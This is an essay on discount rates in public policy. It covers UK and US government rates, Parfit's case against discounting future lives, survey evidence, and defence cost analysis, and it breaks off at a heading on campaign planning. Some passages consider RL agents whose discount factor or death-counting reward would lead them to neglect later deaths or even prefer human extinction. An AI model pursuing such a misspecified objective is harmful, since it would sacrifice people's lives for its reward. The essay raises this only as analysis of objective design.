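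A lower rate is a rough way to represent this. Cutting the rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the present value of a payment in 30 years by 55%, but of a payment next year by only 1.5%, even though the money would be just as useful in a disaster next year as in a later one. Freeman and Groom point out that appraisers can instead adjust the benefits for risk. That would be more accurate for protection against a disaster that could come soon. They also want the 1.5% rate to be used only in exceptional cases, with the Treasury's consent for each project.

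Beyond 125 years, the review recommends no standard rate for either type of project. Small errors in the rate compound over such periods. Using 2.5% instead of 2% lowers the present value of a benefit by 14% at 30 years and by 62% at 200 years. Freeman and Groom recommend that analysts instead estimate the effects on people's welfare explicitly. They recommend the same for the largest projects at any horizon, because a project that changes the growth of the whole economy also changes g, which the Ramsey rule takes as given.

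The review would also drop the second calculation, which leaves out δ. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of welfare, and that appraisals of long-term projects should list undiscounted benefits year by year so that people can discuss fairness separately. A single rate is easier to use, but when the parameters have such wide ranges, it hides how much a decision depends on them.

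### What the Treasury has accepted

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would lower its discount rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a headline rate of 3% in his Budget. The update log in the online edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) dates the manual's change in approach to discounting to 28 October.

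The Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The Treasury also promised to review the rate every five years. Because it did not accept every recommendation, a headline rate of 3% does not mean that the 1.5% rate and the later bands are also policy. Anyone appraising a project should take those figures from the updated Green Book, not the review.

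### The United States: from 7% to 2% and back

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies guidance on assessing new regulations in Circular A-4. Under the September 2003 version, agencies should report results at two discount rates, 7% and 3%. The 7% rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 3% rate represents time preference and is based on the real yield on long-term government bonds.

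By 2023, real bond yields had been low for years. OMB's November 2023 revision replaced both figures with a default of 2% and allowed lower rates for the distant future. OMB dropped the 7% rate because it judged that the shadow price of capital was a better way to account for displaced investment.

The revision lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%. Other rules cover the government's own purchases, including those for defence.

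Suppose a regulation costs 100 million dollars now and prevents one billion dollars of damage in 50 years. The benefit is worth 372 million dollars today at a 2% discount rate, 228 million at 3% and 34 million at 7%. The regulation passes under the 2023 circular, which uses 2%. Under the 2003 circular it passes at 3% but fails at 7%, which gives officials more room to decide either way. The evidence about saving and growth had hardly changed between the two decisions, which suggests the reversal had more to do with views on regulation than with new estimates.

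### Yearly rates as horizons

Substituting γ = 1/(1 + r) into 1/(1−γ) gives the effective horizon that a yearly rate implies:

effective horizon = (1 + r)/r = 1 + 1/r years

| Rate | Example | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, return on private capital | 15 years | 10 years | 0.001 |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus | 19 years | 13 years | 0.005 |
| 3.5% | UK until October 2026 | 30 years | 20 years | 0.032 |
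| 3% | UK headline rate; US, time preference | 34 years | 23 years | 0.052 |
| 2% | US circular of 2023 | 51 years | 35 years | 0.138 |
| 1.5% | UK review, disaster protection | 68 years | 47 years | 0.226 |
| 1.4% | Stern | 72 years | 50 years | 0.249 |

The table uses constant rates. Declining rates lengthen the horizon, most where the rate is already low. If the last band of the review's schedule continued forever, the total weight would give a horizon of 38 years instead of 34 for standard projects, and 103 years instead of 68 for disaster protection.

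These horizons are only partly comparable with an agent's. An agent's γ discounts its rewards, which are whatever its designer wants it to maximise, whereas a government's rate discounts money, which is only a means to welfare. Much of the government's rate reflects the expectation that future people will be richer. In the review's version of the Ramsey rule, only the 0.5% for pure time preference discounts welfare itself, and that rate alone gives a horizon of 201 years. A horizon of 34 years therefore does not mean that the UK government cares little about people in 2100.

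Copying a government's 3% into an agent could easily be a mistake. The rate may be sensible if the agent's reward is money for a population that is growing richer. If the reward already measures welfare, or counts something like avoided injuries, most of the 3% has no justification, and the agent would be far more short-sighted than the government it was meant to imitate. The 1% risk premium can't be used as a hazard rate either, because it reflects when a project pays off, not the chance that it ends.

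Governments also adjust benefits before discounting them, so the published rate can differ from the rate at which a particular benefit loses value. Freeman and Groom recommend that, by default, the price of what nature provides, such as clean water from a wetland, should rise in line with incomes. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the present value of the same amount of clean water falls by about 1.5% for each year of delay. That gives the wetland an effective horizon of 69 years, twice that of a road whose benefits keep the same price.

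## Whether future lives should count for less

Flood barriers, vaccines and pollution controls prevent deaths as well as financial losses, often many years later. If a government applies its discount rate to those deaths, each one counts for less the later it comes. The table shows how many deaths today would count the same as 100 deaths 50 years from now.

| Yearly rate | Example | 100 deaths in 50 years count as |
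|---|---|---|
| 0% | No discounting | 100 |
| 1.5% | UK, health effects | 47.5 |
| 3.5% | UK, standard rate until October 2026 | 17.9 |
| 7% | US, return on private capital | 3.4 |

At 7%, preventing four deaths today would take priority over preventing 100 deaths in 50 years. The table uses constant rates, but the UK's rates fall after year 30, so HM Treasury's official factors give slightly higher figures of 49.6 at the health rate and 19.7 at the standard rate.

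Most reasons for discounting money do not apply to lives. An extra £100 adds less to the welfare of someone who is already rich, but a rich person does not lose less by dying. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes between discounting an outcome because it brings less welfare and discounting the welfare itself. Only the second is pure time preference, δ, so the dispute over future lives is largely about δ.

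He also distinguishes between discounting one's own future welfare and discounting other people's. A smoker who cares little about his health at 70 will bear the result himself, but a government that discounts deaths in 50 years is deciding for other people, many of whom are not yet born.

### The case against pure time preference

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argues that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. Later effects are often less certain and often fall on richer people. Parfit accepts that these facts matter, but they correlate only roughly with time, so he wants policymakers to count them directly. He compares time with distance, noting that nobody proposes to care less about people by a fixed percentage per yard, even though our families usually live nearer to us than strangers do.

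Parfit returned to the subject with the economist Tyler Cowen in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 1%, one death 2,000 years ago would count the same as 440 million deaths today. Even at 0.5%, the UK's figure for δ, it would count the same as about 21,000.

Some policies protect people more than two thousand years from now. The economist Kenneth Arrow gives the example of nuclear waste, where regulators require the probability of a leak within 10,000 years to be very small. He concludes that such rules involve virtually no discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death 1,000 years from now would count only 0.00005 times as much as a death today, so there would be little reason to protect anyone that far ahead.

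The most common defence of discounting is that predictions about the distant future are less reliable. Parfit accepts that a harm should get less weight if it is less likely, but not that it should count for less if it does happen. Uncertainty also does not grow by a fixed percentage each year, and some predictions become more likely to be true as time passes. For example, a waste container that corrodes slowly is more likely to leak in its third century than in its first, but a discount rate would give the later leak less weight.

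Another defence is based on opportunity cost. Burgess and Zerbe (2011), in *Appropriate Discounting for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recommend a rate of 6% to 8% for the United States because public projects use funds that could have earned about that much elsewhere. They say the field has not resolved whether lives and health should be exempt from discounting. If applied to lives, these rates would make 100 deaths 50 years from now count the same as 2.1 to 5.4 deaths today.

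Parfit replies that people can reinvest money but not every benefit. If an airport destroys a stretch of countryside, then every year people lose the pleasure of walking there. Nobody could have invested next year's walks to produce more walks later, so opportunity cost gives no reason to count the later walks for less.

His other example is a policy that causes genetic deformities. Suppose the government will pay each victim 100,000 dollars, and money earns 5% a year. It must set aside about 95,000 dollars now for a victim next year, but only about 38,000 for a victim in 20 years. The later compensation is cheaper, but the deformity is just as bad. If the government is never going to pay, for instance because it cannot tell which deformities its policy caused, even the financial difference disappears. A discount rate still gives the later victim less weight, whether or not anyone sets money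 aside.

A stronger argument is that later generations will be richer. Parfit calls it a good argument for giving less weight to money that goes to them, and adds that fairness may also favour the poorer generation. But this argument depends on their wealth rather than on when they are born, so it fails if they turn out to be poorer. The Ramsey rule has separate terms for the two, μg for wealth and δ for time.

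Special ties are a more serious challenge, since most people think they may put their own children ahead of strangers. Parfit allows that this could justify some discounting by kinship, but he thinks the discount should level off. At a rate of 2.3% a year, each 30-year generation counts half as much as the one before. People in the sixth generation would then count half as much as people in the fifth, although both are about equally distant relatives. He also holds that kinship makes no difference when our actions inflict severe harm, such as poisoning a stranger's child.

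In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen thinks philosophers have neglected this type of reason. He suggests that their broad agreement that δ should be zero may come from overlooking what people owe to those close to them. His case is most plausible for benefits that a community could reasonably keep for itself, and weaker for deaths from pollution, because the community causes those deaths.

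Discounting by generation is also hard because generations overlap. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that many children alive in 2012 would still be alive in 2100. They will share the world with people born much later, so weighting lives by birth year would treat people alive at the same time unequally.

### The risk that there will be no future people

Even with δ at zero, a government may discount future lives because humanity may die out before then. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the figure Stern used, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. The expected number of lives saved by a measure that would save 100 people in year 100 is then about 90. At 1% a year, it falls to about 37.

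A discount for extinction risk reflects the chance that future people will exist, much as the hazard reading of γ treats it as a chance of survival. This fits Parfit's view because their lives count in full if they do exist. The rate should therefore be based on evidence about extinction, which is scarce, rather than on how much the present generation cares about future people.

A fixed rate also cannot describe a policy that changes the risk of extinction. If a policy permanently halves the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, humanity's expected future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000. If we also apply a pure time preference δ of 0.5%, the effective horizon grows only from about 168 years to 183. Pure time preference thus shrinks the benefit from a doubling to a gain of 9%, even though δ is small enough to look harmless in an ordinary appraisal.

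### How much a zero rate could demand

If a sacrifice today gives every later generation a small benefit forever, the undiscounted benefits add up to infinity and would justify a sacrifice of any size. Defenders of discounting regard this conclusion as absurd. Infinite sums also lead designers to discount rewards in endless tasks.

A simple growth model shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a society's wealth earns 5% a year however much it saves, and μ = 1. The plan with the highest discounted welfare is to consume a fixed share of wealth each year:

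share consumed = 1 − γ, where γ = 1/(1 + δ)

Income here means the most the society could consume without reducing its wealth. The society saves 59% of its income at δ = 2% and 90% at δ = 0.5%. As δ approaches zero, it saves nearly all of its income, and each generation consumes very little for the sake of later generations that will do the same.

The result depends heavily on the other assumptions. With μ = 2, the society gives the poorer present more weight and saves 49% even at δ = 0. Returns on capital would also fall as wealth accumulates, making further saving less attractive. A positive δ is therefore only one way to avoid extreme sacrifice.

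Parfit would limit the sacrifice directly, by saying that morality cannot require more than a certain amount from any generation. He points out that a discount rate applies even when no extra sacrifice is involved. Suppose the same money could prevent either a disaster that kills 1,000 people in 10 years or one that kills 5,000 in 100 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first counts as 744 deaths and the second as 260, so a government using that rate would prevent the smaller disaster. Concern about excessive sacrifice cannot justify that choice, because both options cost the present generation the same.

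His proposal does not set the limit, so a government would still have to decide how much is too much. But it would at least be deciding that disputed question directly, rather than indirectly through a choice of δ.

### The postponement paradox

Discounting money but not lives creates another problem. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) shows that every programme then looks better if it starts later, as long as the ability to save lives does not decline too quickly.

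Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves ten lives in the year it starts, whenever that is. The table shows its cost discounted at 3.5% and the lives saved discounted at three rates.

| Start | Present value of cost | Cost per life, lives at 0% | Cost per life, lives at 1.5% | Cost per life, lives at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £1,000,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| In 1 year | £966,000 | £96,600 | £98,100 | £100,000 |
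| In 20 years | £503,000 | £50,300 | £67,700 | £100,000 |
| In 100 years | £32,100 | £3,200 | £14,200 | £100,000 |

If lives are discounted at 0%, waiting 20 years halves the cost per life saved. The calculation will give the same result in 20 years, so a government that follows it never starts the programme. Discounting lives and costs at the same rate removes the incentive to wait, which is why Keeler and Cretin recommend it.

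One reply is that opportunities to save lives often do decline. Someone who will die this year without treatment cannot benefit from a programme that starts in 20 years. If the cost of saving a life rises by 3.5% a year, postponement gains nothing even when lives are undiscounted. A health service that must spend its budget this year also cannot wait. It chooses among treatments that all start now, so the paradox does not affect its choice.

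The paradox also depends on comparing costs per life. If a government puts a money value on each life, it can instead compare total benefits with total costs. Delaying the example programme by a year saves about £34,000. If each life is valued at £2 million, the benefits are £20 million, and a year's delay reduces their value by about £296,000 at a 1.5% discount rate, so the programme should start now. With these two rates, waiting a year is better only if the benefits are less than about 2.3 times the cost. If lives are discounted at 0%, waiting is always better, however large the benefits are. The paradox is therefore a strong objection to combining a zero rate on lives with a positive rate on money, but a much weaker objection to a moderate gap between the two rates.

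Waiting looks attractive because £1 million invested at 3.5% becomes £1.99 million in 20 years, enough to save almost 20 people instead of ten. If somebody would invest the money and then spend it on the programme, even a person who values all lives equally has a good reason to wait, so the argument for waiting doesn't show that a later death matters less. Usually no one has made such a commitment, and the ten people die while the money goes elsewhere.

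### What people say about present and future lives

Parfit considers the argument that a democratic government should care less about the distant future if most of its voters do. He replies that voters' preferences bear on whether the government may override the majority, but not on whether the majority is right. A government that wants to follow public opinion still needs to know what that opinion is.

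Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, describe telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households between 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, respondents chose between two pollution programmes with the same cost, one that would save 100 lives now and another that would save 200 in 25 years. A second question changed the number of later lives or the delay, depending on the first answer. The table gives the number of later lives that the median respondent considered equal to one life today. The implied rates assume continuous compounding.

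| Delay | Survey and sample used | Later lives equal to one today | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National, 475 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | National, 480 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland, 462 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington area, 528 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland, 442 | 44 | 3.8% |

The discount rate for lives falls with delay, as it does for money in experiments. In the national survey, the median rate for money over five years was 20%, not far above the rate for lives.

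Respondents differed widely around these medians. With a delay of 100 years, 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. At every delay shown in the published curves, about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Respondents with children under 18 at home discounted future lives more heavily over delays of 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while the children were still young.

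The respondents' explanations make it doubtful that the surveys measure δ. In the Washington survey, 31% of those who always chose to save lives today expected better technology to save people in the future, and another 15% said the future was uncertain. Neither reason implies that a later death matters less. About 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to true time preference. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that short telephone interviews are an imperfect way to study hard choices and that the order of the questions slightly affected the answers. They still find it reassuring that the public seems to agree with discounting lives at about the same rate as money.

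Other questions produce very different answers. In a 2003 study, Shane Frederick gave 401 people different versions of the survey, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. One of his questions, described in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017), asked respondents to choose between saving 300 people in their own generation and saving 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal split.

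Both programmes save 300 people, so anyone who gives later lives even slightly less weight and compares the weighted totals should choose the first. The 80% may have had a δ of zero, or they may have liked an even division. Either way, their choice does not fit the heavy discounting in the earlier surveys.

Graham and colleagues then asked a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults about policies to save lives and to prevent severe flood damage. Each respondent chose among three policies that divided the benefits differently across the same three generations. For both lives and floods, only a minority chose the policy that most benefited their own generation. The phrase "your grandchildren's generation" probably makes people think of their families, while "100 years from now" makes them think of strangers and uncertainty. Public opinion therefore gives a government little help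 in choosing δ, since people's answers can depend largely on how the question is worded.

### The UK's separate rate for health

The UK's February 2026 guidance discounts effects on health and life at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%. HM Treasury leaves out the 2% wealth effect because an extra year of life does not bring less welfare as incomes rise. The remaining 1.5% consists of 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophic risk. The health rate falls to 1.286% from year 31 and 1.071% from year 76.

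Parfit's objection applies directly only to the 0.5%, which by itself would make 100 deaths in 50 years count as 78. Adding the 1% for catastrophe lowers the figure to 47.5. But 1% seems too high to reflect only the chance of extinction, and it is hard to see why its premium for economic risk should make a death count for less.

Freeman and Groom proposed in their 2026 review to replace the separate health rate with health values that rise over time, like the price of clean water in the wetland example. An appraiser would discount everything at the same rate but give a life saved in 50 years a higher money value than one saved today, because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. If the value rises at a rate h, a life saved in t years has the present value

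value today × [(1 + h)/(1 + r)]ᵗ

With r = 3% and h = 1.5%, 100 deaths in 50 years count as 48, almost the same as before.

Raising the value of a life as incomes grow shows why the weight of a life falls more slowly than that of money, but it also makes the calculation depend on a forecast of incomes. If growth stopped and appraisers froze the value of a life but kept the 3% rate, 100 deaths 50 years from now would count as only 23 today. That would be a mistake, because much of the 3% rests on growth, so appraisers would have to lower the rate too.

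### A discount factor applied to deaths

Suppose an agent plans investment in water treatment in monthly steps, with a reward of −1 for every death and γ = 0.99. Fifty years is 600 steps, so 100 deaths fifty years from now count as much as 0.24 of a death today. The agent would let all 100 people die to prevent one death today. Its yearly discount rate is more than 25 times the UK's δ.

The reward counts deaths, not money, so it shouldn't be discounted on the grounds that future people will be richer. If the agent can invest money and use the returns to save people later, those returns belong in its model of the environment rather than in the discount factor γ. Unless γ reflects only the chance that the process ends, it acts as pure time preference, giving later deaths less weight just because they happen later. This is true even if the designer added γ to make training stable.

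The chance that an agent will be replaced is a good reason to discount what it might do later, but not later deaths caused by what it has already done. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the operator will replace the agent, and the designer sets γ to 0.9 to represent this. If the agent pollutes a river, people may die 20 years later whether or not it is still running, yet each of those deaths has a weight of only 0.12.

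If the only reason to discount is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, γ should be about 0.99992 per month. One hundred deaths 50 years from now then count as much as 95 today, and the effective horizon is 1,000 years.

Even this γ is safe only if the agent cannot affect the risk and the reward measures more than the number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year, which adds up to around 60 billion deaths over an expected 1,000 years, while immediate extinction would cause about eight billion. An agent that minimised deaths would therefore prefer extinction, because extinction prevents the births of people who would later die. Counting years of life gained or lost would remove that incentive, provided the total includes the lives of people not yet born.

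Training with a horizon of 12,000 monthly steps may be impractical. A designer can use a lower discount factor during training and still compare the finished policies by their undiscounted effects on people's lives.

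## Discounting in defence spending and the cost of wars

A government can compare a flood barrier's discounted benefits with its cost because the damage it prevents has a price, but what a tank force achieves has no comparable price. Melese, Richter and Solomon explain in *Military Cost-Benefit Analysis (CBA)* that defence analysts therefore usually replace money benefits with measures of effectiveness. In this approach, called cost-effectiveness analysis, the analysts look for the cheapest way to reach a given level of effectiveness. Discounting matters here because one option often costs more now and another more later.

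### Two ways to buy the same capability

*Choosing the Discount Rate for Defense Decisionmaking* (Shishko, 1976), a RAND report, gives an example in which the government has decided to make its tank force more effective. It can either make the existing tanks more reliable or buy just enough extra tanks of the old kind to get the same improvement. Both options cost money, so both have a negative present value, and the analyst picks the one that costs less.

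Shishko gives no figures for the tanks, but a simple example shows how the discount rate affects the choice. Suppose better reliability costs 100 million dollars now and 10 million a year for 20 years, while extra tanks cost 60 million now and 14 million a year over the same period.

| Real discount rate | Present cost of better reliability | Present cost of extra tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 264 million | 289 million |
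| 8% | 198 million | 197 million |
| 10% | 185 million | 179 million |

At a 2% discount rate, improving reliability is cheaper by 25 million. At 10%, buying the extra tanks is cheaper, because discounting removes most of the present value of their higher running costs. The two options break even at about 7.7%.

Shishko insists that a country should not use the discount rate to decide how much defence to buy. Doing so would require a money value for military output, which doesn't exist, so he leaves that decision to the political process. If more reliable tanks mean that the same force needs fewer of them, analysts can use discounting to show that there is a saving, but not to decide whether to spend it on more tanks or return it to taxpayers.

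This separation is sound in principle but holds less well in practice. A high discount rate makes any system with large costs late in its life look cheaper, so politicians may buy more of it.

Shishko supported a real discount rate of 8% to 10%. He compared ten recommendations, which ranged from 4.6% to 10.6% after he subtracted inflation where necessary. He thought the best evidence came from two studies of what capital earned in private use, so his range follows the opportunity cost approach rather than time preference. He admitted that the official 10% rate at the time was a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The business risk in those private returns differs from the risk that a weapon stops working against an enemy.

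### A saving that shrinks in wartime

Shishko's main numerical example is about automating a class of American destroyer escorts to reduce their crews. The investment costs 1.1 and saves 1.5 in the next period if there is peace. If there is war, it saves only 0.5, because two thirds of the ships are lost. The chance of peace is 90%.

A dollar saved in wartime is worth more than one saved in peacetime, because resources are scarcer. Shishko represents this with a discount rate of 5% for the period if there is war and 30% if there is peace. A payment that arrives in either case then has a rate of about 27%. He compares five ways to do the calculation:

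| Savings counted | Rate for the period | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime savings only | 27% | +0.081 |
| Peacetime savings only | 30% | +0.054 |
| Average of peace and war | 27% | +0.003 |
| Average of peace and war | 30% | −0.023 |
| Each outcome separately | 30% in peace, 5% in war | −0.014 |

The last row includes both the chance of each outcome and the value of money in that outcome, and by this calculation the project should be rejected. An analyst who ignores war because it is unlikely would accept the project. Raising the discount rate from 27% to 30% changes the result by less than 0.03, whereas including the war changes it by almost 0.08. Shishko concludes that the procedure probably matters more than the rate.

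Protection against war brings the greatest benefits when money is most valuable, whereas automation brings its lowest returns at those times. This is why the UK review proposed a lower discount rate for protection against war.

### An opponent who works to reduce the return

Business investments can fail too, but Shishko treats an opponent's deliberate efforts to make an investment fail as what distinguishes defence investment. If new ships become a threat, the opponent may develop a missile that makes them so vulnerable that their owner retires them, ending the savings from their automation.

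In his basic model, a system costs C now and brings a benefit S each year until the opponent deploys a countermeasure, after which it brings nothing. Let q be the chance that a year passes without a countermeasure. Countermeasures then act as a constant hazard, so

present value = −C + S × [q/(1 + r) + (q/(1 + r))² + …]

The yearly discount factor is therefore γ = q/(1 + r). With r = 9% and q = 0.9, γ is 0.826 instead of 0.917, and the effective horizon falls from about 12 years to less than 6. A benefit of 10 million dollars a year for 20 years is worth 91 million without countermeasures and 46 million with them.

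The single rate that gives the same result is

(1 + r)/q − 1 = 1.09/0.9 − 1 ≈ 21%

Shishko's printed answer of 10% is too low because he uses 0.09 in his formula for the extra premium, which needs one plus the discount rate, 1.09. This error reduces the premium from 12 percentage points to one. At 10%, the 20 years of benefits appear to be worth 85 million, so a system that costs 60 million would pass when it should fail.

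### Why a flat premium is a poor substitute

In that example, adding 12 percentage points to the discount rate gives exactly the right present value. This works because the risk is the same every year, a countermeasure removes the whole benefit, and every later amount is a benefit that the countermeasure can remove. Real systems rarely meet all these conditions.

The risk usually grows as the opponent studies the system. In Shishko's second model, the chance of getting through year k without a countermeasure is e^(−0.05k), which is 95% in the first year and 61% in the tenth. The chance that the system still works after t years is the product of these yearly chances. The table compares the correct weight of each year's benefit with the weight under a flat rate of 26.6%, chosen to be right in year 5. (Shishko gives 10.5% for that year, because of the same slip.)

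| Year | Chance that the system still works | Correct weight, r = 9% | Weight at a flat 26.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.873 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.027 | 0.094 |
| 15 | 0.2% | 0.0007 | 0.029 |

The flat rate gives the early years too little weight and year 10 more than three times its proper weight. It therefore favours systems that deliver their benefits late, which opponents have the most time to defeat.

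A premium also reduces the present value of costs that the opponent cannot remove. Suppose the owner must pay 50 million to dispose of the system in year 20, whether or not it still works. The present value of that payment is 8.9 million at a 9% discount rate but 1.1 million at 21%, so a premium added out of caution makes the system look cheaper to own.

The opponent's choices also link the risks of different systems. If the opponent has a limited budget for countermeasures, each new system draws some of that money away from the others. An opponent that succeeds against one system is then more likely to fail against the rest. Shishko gives this as one reason the United States relies on a triad of nuclear forces rather than a single system. A premium set separately for each project ignores this link, so it undervalues the second and third systems. The benefit of having several systems is smaller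 if the opponent responds by raising its budget, and Shishko notes that the probability of war may itself depend on what a country builds.

Chermak, Lowe and Webb (1997), in *A New Look at a New Discount Rate*, reach a similar conclusion from experience of teaching defence officials. They hold that discounting is unsuited to uncertain forecasts, and recommend varying the forecast costs instead. Adding a premium to the discount rate requires a guess at the probability of a countermeasure, just as an explicit model does. Raising the rate from 9% to 12% to allow for countermeasures is the same as assuming a constant 2.7% chance of one each year. With an explicit model, someone who knows the opponent can at least dispute the figure.

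### The rates that apply to American defence

The Defense Department's Instruction 7041.3 set a discount rate of 10% in 1966. OMB used the same rate in 1972 in Circular A-94, its guidance on analysing federal programmes. When Chermak and colleagues asked their students what a discount rate was, most answered "10%" because the figure had been in use for so long.

By then, OMB had replaced the fixed rate with several, and its rules governed most defence analyses. According to Chermak and colleagues, analysts comparing weapons systems with equal or unmeasurable benefits had to use the interest rate on government debt with a maturity matching the system's lifetime. The same rule applied to choosing between leasing and buying military housing. Analysts had to discount a programme that Congress had not yet approved at 7%, because it competed with uses of money outside defence.

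OMB updates the interest rates every year in the circular's Appendix C. Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, a memorandum he issued as OMB's director on 6 March, gives these figures:

| Length of project | Real rate | Nominal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 years | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 4.0% |
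| 30 years | 2.0% | 4.1% |

Analysts use the real rates for costs in constant prices and the nominal rates for amounts that include inflation, such as lease payments. For project lengths between those listed, they may interpolate, which gives a four-year project a real rate of 1.2%. For projects longer than 30 years, they may use the 30-year rate.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, keeps the rates in effect through December 2026. They apply to cost-effectiveness analysis, including lease-or-buy decisions, but not to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

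For a 30-year system, lowering the discount rate from 10% to 2% raises the weight of a cost in the final year nearly tenfold, from 0.057 to 0.552. It also reverses the choice between reliable tanks and extra ones in the earlier example. The new rates are forecasts of the government's borrowing costs, so they include no allowance for an opponent's countermeasures. An analyst who uses them has to account for countermeasures in the estimate of effectiveness, which is where they belong according to Shishko's argument.

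### Costs that outlast a war

Wars keep costing money long after the fighting ends, above all for veterans' medical care and disability payments. Bilmes (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of United States Care for Veterans*, estimates that caring for veterans of the wars after 11 September 2001 will cost the United States between 2.2 and 2.5 trillion dollars by 2050. The government had not yet paid most of this when American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021.

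The discount rate has a large effect on the present value of costs this late. Suppose a government owes 30 equal yearly payments that total 2 trillion dollars in constant prices. The table shows their present value a year before the first payment, and 20 years before that, when the government might be deciding whether to go to war.

| Real discount rate | Present value just before payments begin | Present value 20 years earlier |
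|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 billion | 2,000 billion |
| 2% | 1,493 billion | 1,005 billion |
| 3.5% | 1,226 billion | 616 billion |
| 7% | 827 billion | 214 billion |
| 10% | 628 billion | 93 billion |

A bill of 2 trillion dollars, discounted to the eve of the war, comes to about 93 billion at the rate the Defense Department used in 1966 and about a trillion at the current long-term rate. A published total for a war therefore means little without its discount rate and valuation date. Readers also need to know whether the amounts include future inflation, because applying a real rate to nominal amounts makes the total too high.

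Even so, the discount rate probably explains less of the disagreement over the cost of the Iraq war than the choice of which costs to count. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006), in *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, report that the United States had spent 251 billion dollars on operations in Iraq by the end of 2005. Congressional Budget Office estimates implied total direct costs of about 500 billion dollars. Bilmes and Stiglitz thought these figures greatly understated the true cost.

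Bilmes and Stiglitz estimated that the Iraq war would cost as much as $2 trillion, including future budget costs and the economic effects of lost lives, interrupted jobs and higher oil prices. Later that year, they wrote in the *Milken Institute Review* that even this seemed low (Bilmes and Stiglitz, 2006). By then, more than 2,500 American troops had died and close to 20,000 had been wounded. In *The Financial Legacy of Afghanistan and Iraq*, Bilmes later estimated that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would together cost $4 trillion to $6 trillion, including replacement of military equipment. The largest part of that total had yet to be paid.

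Some of the added items are more disputable than others. Disability payments are a legal obligation, but estimating the war's share of a rise in the oil price requires assuming what the price would have been without the war.

### War compared with containment

The alternative to a war also costs money, so a comparison has to include both costs. Before 2003, the United States and its allies contained Iraq with sanctions, patrols and forces stationed nearby. The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared the two policies in *War in Iraq versus Containment* (2006), using what people could have expected in early 2003. They estimated the present value of the war's cost to the United States at between 100 and 870 billion dollars. They put the cost of containment at nearly 300 billion, or as much as 700 billion once they added several security risks.

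Containment is a stream of yearly payments with no fixed end, so its present value depends on both the discount rate and how long the threat lasts. Suppose it costs 15 billion a year, and each year there is a 3% chance that the threat ends before the next payment. These are round numbers for illustration:

| Real discount rate | Yearly chance that the threat ends | Present value of containment |
|---|---|---|
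| 2% | 3% | 291 billion |
| 2% | 1% | 495 billion |
| 7% | 3% | 146 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% halves the cost of containment but hardly changes the cost of an invasion in the first year. A high rate therefore favours containment, though less so if the war would lead to large costs for veterans, because the higher rate also reduces the present value of those costs. The forecast of how long the threat will last matters about as much as the rate. Containment costs more the longer the hostile government survives, so assuming that it will soon fall makes containment look cheap.

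The forecast of the war was the weakest part of the comparison. Davis, Murphy and Topel's highest estimate of the war's cost is nearly nine times their lowest. Because the costs fall mainly in the first few years, switching between the usual discount rates could not produce a gap that wide.

### Losses that the totals omit

All of these totals, including Bilmes's figure for veterans' care, measure costs to the United States. Davis, Murphy and Topel examined what would happen to Iraqis separately and did not include it in the cost. They expected more Iraqis to die under containment than in a war, and most survivors to be better off after a change of government. They based these judgements on the outlook in early 2003, before the years of violence that followed the invasion.

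Leaving out the other country's losses can change the estimated cost of a war more than any choice of discount rate. Suppose a war kills 100,000 people there in its first few years. Valuing each life at 5 million dollars would add 500 billion dollars to the cost, as much as the whole official projection of direct American spending in Iraq. Injuries, destroyed homes and the flight of refugees would add more.

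A lower discount rate would not correct the omission. These deaths happen early, so if the analyst counted them, they would keep nearly all their weight at either 2% or 7%. An agent planning with γ close to 1 would also ignore them if its reward included only its own side's losses.

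## Discount factors in campaign planning

Defence analysts discount what a weapon costs over its lifetime. A model of a military campaign can also discount the results of the fighting, so that losing a city this month counts for more than losing it next year. The discount factor then affects which attacks the model recommends and how much weight it gives to what happens after the war.

### A campaign as a discounted game

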